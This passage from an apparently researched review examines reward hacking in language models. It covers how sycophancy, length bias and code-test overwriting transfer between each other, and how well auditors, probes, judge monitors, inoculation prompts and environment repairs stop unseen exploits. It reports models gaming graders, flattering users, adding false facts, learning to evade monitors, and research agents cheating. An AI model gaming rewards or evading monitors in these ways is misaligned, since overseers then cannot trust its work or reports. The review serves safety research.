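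| Tested on | Trained on none of the three | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, although the model never received a reward for agreeing with anyone. Training directly on sycophancy raised it by 36.2 points, so the indirect training had 62% of the direct effect. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming by 24.1 points, which was 42% of the effect of training directly on code gaming.

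Two of Beigi and colleagues' claims don't match the table. They write that training on all three domains gives higher hack rates than training on any single domain. This holds for length bias, but for sycophancy and code gaming, the model trained on all three scores slightly below the one trained on that domain alone. They also write that code gaming spreads most strongly, but training on sycophancy raised the hack rates in the other two domains by more (27.1 and 24.1 points, compared with 22.5 and 23.3 for code gaming).

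It is unclear whether the table describes the Hacker or an ordinary model, because its trained-domain rates for sycophancy and code gaming, 72.4% and 61.3%, are identical to those in the paper's main results for ordinary reinforcement learning without an Auditor. The table also has no column for a model trained with a reward that it could not exploit, so some of the spread could be a general effect of further training, as with the harmless examples given to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

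Beigi and colleagues mapped the reward model's internal activations for exploitative answers and found sycophantic and overlong answers in almost the same region, with code gaming in a separate cluster nearby. Yet training on length bias raised sycophancy by only 5.6 points, a quarter of the increase from training on code gaming. Flattening activations into a map can distort distances, but on this evidence the closest exploits didn't spread to each other the most. This counts somewhat against the prediction that similar exploit types transfer best, and somewhat in favour of a shared tendency.

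### Why spreading does not imply receding

Fine-tuning on written examples differs from reinforcement learning because it gives the model exploits that it would otherwise have to find itself. EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to find exploits from examples but made little progress on their own. This difference matters most for djinn and *School of Reward Hacks*. Khalifa and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, which seems to account for most of Qwen3-8B's hacking on HumanEval. The model's hack rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes experiments with increasingly serious opportunities to exploit the reward, in which success at easy exploits made later ones more likely and sometimes led to reward tampering that was not part of training.

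The differences between models are a harder problem. GPT-OSS and Qwen could find the same share of djinn's withheld exploits, but one used them unasked at least five times as often as the other. Llama 3.1 8B learned nothing from examples that made Qwen2.5-7B cheat almost constantly. A developer can't assume that a transfer rate measured on one model holds for another, just as a result for L1 and L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 did not predict the result on MNIST.

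The objection that matters most for countermeasures is that a tendency can spread when taught without receding when a developer penalises part of it. An invented model shows how. Let the log-odds of using an exploit be a general tendency g plus a habit s specific to that exploit type:

probability of exploit i = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + sᵢ))

At first g is −4 and every s is 0, so the model uses each exploit about 2% of the time. Training then teaches it exploit A, which raises g to −2 and A's own s to 3. The model now uses A 73% of the time. It uses B, which it never saw in training, 12% of the time, up from 2%.

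Now the developer penalises A until its rate is back to 2%. Two changes would satisfy the penalty equally well. Training can lower g from −2 to −7, which nearly eliminates B, or it can leave g alone and lower A's own s from 3 to −2, in which case the model still uses B 12% of the time. The experiments in which exploits spread show that g can go up, but not whether a penalty on A would lower g or A's s.

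Khalifa and colleagues come closest to testing this. When they penalised cheating on the number puzzles during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate was 15% instead of 38% on HumanEval, and 3% instead of 14% on LeetCodeDataset. But the penalty applied from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model still cheated on almost none of the puzzles, so it mostly kept cheating from becoming more common, which is easier than removing an established habit. The 15% hack rate on HumanEval was also still five times the rate before any training.

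## Whether countermeasures trained on known exploits stop unseen ones

After training a model against an exploit, a developer can test it on new tasks that offer the same exploit or on tasks that offer a different type. For an image classifier trained against L∞ changes, the first test is like using a new photograph with L∞ changes, and the second is like using a rotated photograph. Only the second shows whether the research on images is a good guide to reward exploits.

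Few papers test countermeasures on types of exploit left out of training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) is typical in changing only the task. It measures the hack rate on held-out programming problems where the model can edit the grader, and uses two other problem sets only to check that the model can still program. One of its countermeasures is a penalty from a judge whose prompt names no particular exploit. That penalty might reduce other types of exploit too, but the paper measures the hack rate for only one type.

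Khalifa and colleagues tested a different type of exploit from the one they penalized. They penalized rewriting files in number puzzles, which prevented 23 points of a 35-point rise in Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate on HumanEval, where the exploit was to hardcode answers. This fits the prediction that some, but not all, of the benefit carries over to other types of exploit.

### Carrying a detector from one exploit type to another

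Beigi and colleagues ran a larger test with three exploit types: sycophancy, length bias and code gaming. Their Auditor, which tells genuine responses from exploits, needs examples of both. The genuine ones are responses that people preferred in the reward model's own training data. The exploits come from the Hacker, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good, so each one gets a score for how suspicious it is:

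S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred response and the one people rejected. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. C is 1 if the two directions are the same.

Suppose the reward model gives the rejected response 0.4, the preferred one 0.7 and the Hacker's 1.0, so that G is 1. If the Hacker's response improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one, C might be 0.9 and S only 0.1. If the Hacker's response gains its reward in an unrelated way, C might be 0.1 and S 0.9, and the response can serve as an example of an exploit. The formula has no terms specific to sycophancy, length or code, so an Auditor trained this way might work on exploits of types left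 out of its training.

The trained Auditor then stays fixed and corrects a new model's reward to R · A^γ. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept 78–82% of their reward after the correction and exploits kept 5–7%. When the Auditor had trained on the same exploit type, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Exploit type | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the Auditor | Task performance, ordinary | Task performance, with the Auditor |
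|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% | 79.2 (helpfulness) | 78.6 |
| Length bias | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 157 tokens | 24.1 (overlap with reference summaries) | 25.0 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% | 37.1% (problems solved) | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation with almost no loss in task performance, but code gaming was still nearly five times as common afterward as before reinforcement learning.

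Beigi and colleagues tested whether an Auditor trained on one type of exploit recognises other types. They measured AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. When tested on the same type it was trained on, the Auditor scored 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length bias and 0.84 for code gaming. When trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, it scored 0.75 to 0.77. When trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other two, or the reverse, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

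They then used each Auditor to correct the reward for all three types:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Response length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

The measure of transfer from the worked example earlier divides the fall on an untrained type by the fall that direct training achieves. The sycophancy Auditor lowered code gaming by 13.1 points and the code-gaming Auditor lowered it by 41.7, so the transfer is 31%. The other pairs work out as follows:

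| Auditor trained on | Transfer to sycophancy | Transfer to length bias | Transfer to code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | – | 91% | 31% |
| Length bias | 89% | – | 23% |
| Code gaming | 52% | 55% | – |

All six figures are below 100%, as expected if a countermeasure works best on the types it was trained on, though two come close. Transfer is strongest between similar types. It also differs by direction, as it did between L1 and L∞ training on CIFAR-10. Training an Auditor on code gaming gives about half the benefit of direct training against the other two types, while training on either of those gives a quarter to a third of the benefit of direct training against code gaming.

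The evidence on similarity has a weakness, because nobody ranked the exploit types by similarity before the experiment. Sycophantic and overlong answers lie close together in the reward model's activations, but the Auditor reads those same activations, so their closeness is not independent evidence that the types are alike.

How far an exploit generalizes is a poor guide to how far the defence against it generalizes. Training the Hacker on length bias raised sycophancy only 15% as much as training it on sycophancy did, yet the length-bias Auditor removed 89% as much sycophancy as the sycophancy Auditor.

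Oddly, the code-gaming Auditor halved the effect on sycophancy even though it could barely recognise sycophancy. The correction might be reducing the reward for good and bad responses alike. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.5 keeps only a quarter of its reward, so an unsure Auditor would weaken reinforcement learning in general. The model would then learn less sycophancy and probably less of the task. Task performance in the cross-type runs would show whether this happened, but Beigi and colleagues don't report it.

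The experiment also differs from the image tests in what has to generalise. The baselines are models that had ordinary reinforcement learning on the tested exploit type, so the protected model presumably also trained on tasks that rewarded that exploit, with an Auditor from another setting correcting its reward. A classifier trained on L∞ attacks gets no such correction when it is tested on an L1 attack. A closer parallel would be to train a model with an Auditor on sycophancy alone, then give it programming tasks without an Auditor and count the exploits.

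The Auditor trained on all three types was slightly worse on each than the Auditor trained on that type alone, by 0.8 points, 3 tokens and 1.8 points. Image classifiers trained on several attack families showed a similar but larger shortfall. Because the experiment had no fourth type, it can't show whether adding types to training helps with types left out. It also didn't test exploits that chain two weaknesses.

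### Monitors that have not seen the loophole

Wong and colleagues asked how well a monitor works when its designer doesn't know which exploit the model will find. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments, with ten runs per setting:

- In the coding environment, the model can overwrite the tests by redefining run_tests().
- In the medical environment, a patient's question suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Agreeing with the physician earns 1 point, but agreeing with a wrong patient still earns 0.5.
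- In the biography environment, the reward counts the facts in a paragraph as well as their accuracy, so the model can gain by adding false ones.

They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which they trained on examples from outside the environment. The other was a language model judge given only a general description of reward hacking, though they used some data from the environment to set the score at which it flags a response.

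All runs on the standard coding problems ended in reward hacking without a monitor, and most still did with a penalty from either monitor. The penalised models also learned little. With the loophole closed, the judge-monitored models solved slightly more problems than before training and the probe-monitored models slightly fewer, and both solved far fewer than models trained without a loophole.

Wong and colleagues got much better results from a probe trained on the loophole, using outputs from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in reward hacking, and the probe also suppressed it in new runs. This supports the prediction that a countermeasure works better on the exploits it was trained on. As with the Auditor, the finding concerns the detector, because the experiments didn't check whether a model penalised for overwriting tests also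 avoids other exploits.

The general judge worked better when it was a more capable model. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the trained models solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with the less capable Qwen3 235B, and they hacked less. Both judges had the same prompt and had done about equally well in tests before training. Models trained against a monitor sometimes learned to evade it, so its accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness.

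### When a partly blind monitor still deters

In the coding environment, whether a penalty makes exploits less rewarding than honest work depends on the monitor's accuracy. Passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged attempt loses 3. Wong and colleagues consider a monitor that is right 90% of the time. An exploit earns 3.5 points when the monitor misses it and 0.5 when the monitor catches it, for an average of 0.8. A model that works honestly and solves 35% of the problems earns 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for passing the tests, minus 0.3 for honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. Its average is 1.25, which is higher than the exploit's.

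The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the share of exploits that the monitor catches, f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and s the share of problems the model can solve. Honest work pays better when

s − f > 1 − p

With a monitor that is 90% accurate, the model has to solve more than 20% of the problems, about what it could do on the standard set before training. If the monitor caught only 30% of an unfamiliar exploit type, the model would have to solve more than 80%. Detection fell this low in the biography environment, where the probe caught 68% of the exploits in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

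The condition also suggests giving the model problems it can solve, a countermeasure that doesn't depend on the exploit type. Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, which raised the starting solve rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, 60% of runs then ended in reward hacking, down from all of them. Exploits also appeared about 70 steps later in training, and the models' solve rate on test problems was about four percentage points higher.

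Thaman found the same relationship by testing models on harder versions of his tasks. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is too small to be significant by itself.

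### Penalties, discarded samples and altered prompts

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affects training. Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop reward hacking, but heavier ones reduced it. With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. This resembles the loss of clean accuracy in classifiers after strong adversarial training. The researchers did not test the prediction that training harder on known exploits eventually makes others worse, because they varied the penalty and measured the same exploit.

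Discarding flagged attempts gives the model less information than penalizing them, and it brought no benefit when the judge was the monitor. An earlier round of experiments on the same coding loophole, with three runs per setting, isolated the difference between the two by using a monitor that was always right. The hack rate was about 79% with no countermeasure, about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% when the researchers discarded every successful exploit.

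Some responses solved the problem correctly but also tried to overwrite the tests. These didn't count as successful exploits, so they stayed in training when successful exploits were discarded, and they became more common as training went on. A penalty on successful exploits reduced these attempts too. Whether a countermeasure also reduces closely related behaviour may therefore depend on whether the developer penalises known exploits or only removes them from training.

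After the coding experiments, Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the other two environments. They lowered the score at which the monitor fires and used easier problems. They also chose a stronger judge, and with probes they discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them. These are the changes from the unmonitored runs:

| Environment | Monitor | Change in hack rate | Effect on task performance |
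|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | −23.2 points | None |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points | Similar to the simpler monitor |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points | Similar to the simpler monitor |

In medical chat, both monitors brought the hack rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. The paper's conference abstract reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% across runs, but the full text reports only that some interventions return hacking to its level before training.

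The same method of building monitors therefore worked on three exploit types that have little in common technically, but the researchers chose the probe's training data to suit each environment. The judge's result is more encouraging for unseen exploits, because its prompt describes reward hacking only in general terms. If such a judge can recognise test overwriting, flattery and invented facts, the three share a meaning that it can use. This is the main reason to expect more transfer than image classifiers showed.

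Countermeasures that alter the training prompt depend more on knowing the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by adding a sentence to the training prompt that described the loophole and how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited it in nearly all attempts during training, and in almost none once the sentence was removed. The exploit was the same in training and testing, so the result doesn't show whether the method works on a new type of exploit or, for the puzzles, on a very different task.

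Results were less favourable in the earlier experiments on the coding loophole, where inoculation prompts kept the hack rate low in some runs but the model learned the exploit almost completely in others. The prompt that protected best combined a general request to pass the tests with a description of the loophole, which a developer can write only if they know the loophole. That prompt also lowered coding performance the most.

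### Countermeasures that name no exploit

A developer might hope to avoid exploits by improving reinforcement learning in general. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017. The agent trains on an observed reward, and some games have a different, hidden reward for the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a short path across a tile, but loses points for this only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward includes the penalty either way.

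They turned the games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the observed reward was well ahead of the hidden one:

| Game | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
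| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

An agent that completes laps in Boat Race can reach a hidden reward of about 50. The 14-billion-parameter figures come from runs that had not fully converged, so they are less certain.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried four standard remedies on the smaller models. They gave credit for single steps instead of whole episodes, added a prompt that encouraged exploration, showed the model its last ten steps instead of two, and rewarded more varied output. None corrected the problem. The exploration prompt only delayed the exploit, and a strong bonus for variety made the model incoherent.

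They attribute the failure to the model's initial competence. It finds the shortcut at once and almost never tries the safe path, so training has little safe behaviour to reinforce. The same training worked well in another game, where the observed reward matched the intended behaviour. None of the four remedies uses an example of an exploit, so the study can't compare trained exploits with withheld ones and tests none of the six predictions. It shows that reinforcement learning can keep strengthening an exploit even after changes meant to widen the model's search.

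Anthropic researchers tried to change a model's general picture of itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, generated two large sets of synthetic documents. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, never hacks its reward, and the other a world in which it often does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other and measured how often they exploited the reward:

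| Test and model | No documents | Documents in which Claude never reward hacks | Documents in which Claude often does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, largest test model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Everyday tasks, Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Attempts to overwrite Python tests, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The everyday tasks tempt the model to, for example, exaggerate a product's features in a review. The favourable documents lowered the hack rate on these tasks by about a quarter and also reduced politically sycophantic answers. The fall in test overwriting is too small to mean much. The training contained no demonstrations, so all these evaluations measure transfer from a general description, which had a small effect on more than one exploit type.

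The unfavourable documents had a larger effect, nearly doubling the hack rate in both models. The two sets differed in size, but that probably explains little of the larger effect, because most of the change came early in training. Here too, teaching a tendency was easier than reducing it.

The reduction persisted after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but not after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Models trained on either set of documents also wrote fewer correct Python functions and reached a lower reward in later training. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

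The sixth prediction is that broad pretraining adds transfer that training on particular exploits doesn't. Continued pretraining on documents resembles the broad pretraining in this prediction, but the study doesn't apply the same countermeasure to two models that differ only in the breadth of their pretraining, so the prediction remains untested.

### Several benchmarks for one failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for countermeasures to each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For reward hacking, the agents tried to improve Qwen3.5-2B. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

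The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, the ordinary mean is 50% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes 90% of one gap and none of the other, the geometric mean is zero. Like union robustness, this measure gives a low score to a defence that works well against one test and fails another.

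For all ten failures, the best method by this measure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so the improvement didn't come from a large loss of ability. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This agrees with the fourth prediction's claim that added training types must be diverse to help elsewhere.

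The withheld test is another benchmark for the same failure, and a new benchmark for reward hacking doesn't necessarily contain a new exploit type. The main experiment doesn't train against nine failures and test on the tenth, so its result is weaker evidence about unseen exploits than "held-out benchmark" suggests. The agents also cheated at their own task in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs, sometimes by building training data that imitated a benchmark. The researchers excluded those runs.

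### Repairing the environment

All the countermeasures so far change the model or its reward. Thaman left the models as they were and changed the environment instead. He randomised intermediate outputs, checked each step of a task separately and restricted which files a model could read. He also made the grader stricter about the format of answers and protected the files it depends on. Averaged over 13 models, the results were:

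| Environment | Exploit rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Repaired | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The difference in task success could easily be due to chance. In separate tests, the stricter and better-protected grader cut exploits by 41.5% and restricted file access cut them by 36.9%, so no single repair accounts for the whole reduction.

Thaman's result is much better than that of the first penalties Wong and colleagues tried, which left most runs hacking and kept the models from learning most of what they could have. The two are not strictly comparable, because Thaman tested finished models, while the penalties had to work against reinforcement learning that was still rewarding the exploit. Repairing the environment also leaves the six predictions untested, since it teaches the model nothing that could transfer. A model that would cheat in the original environment would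 presumably still cheat in another with the same flaw.

Fixing a flaw can still block unseen exploits that depend on it, but not others. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

Some developers now search for exploits automatically. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on two large models, lists a multi-layer defence against reward hacking among the measures that kept reinforcement learning stable. As part of this defence, an agent looks for exploits in the training environments, including some that had not come up in training, and the developers repair each environment until the agent finds no more. The protection this gives depends on how well the agent searches. Just as a stronger attack removed DINOv2's apparent resistance to L∞ changes, a stronger agent might find exploits in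 an environment where an earlier agent had found none left.
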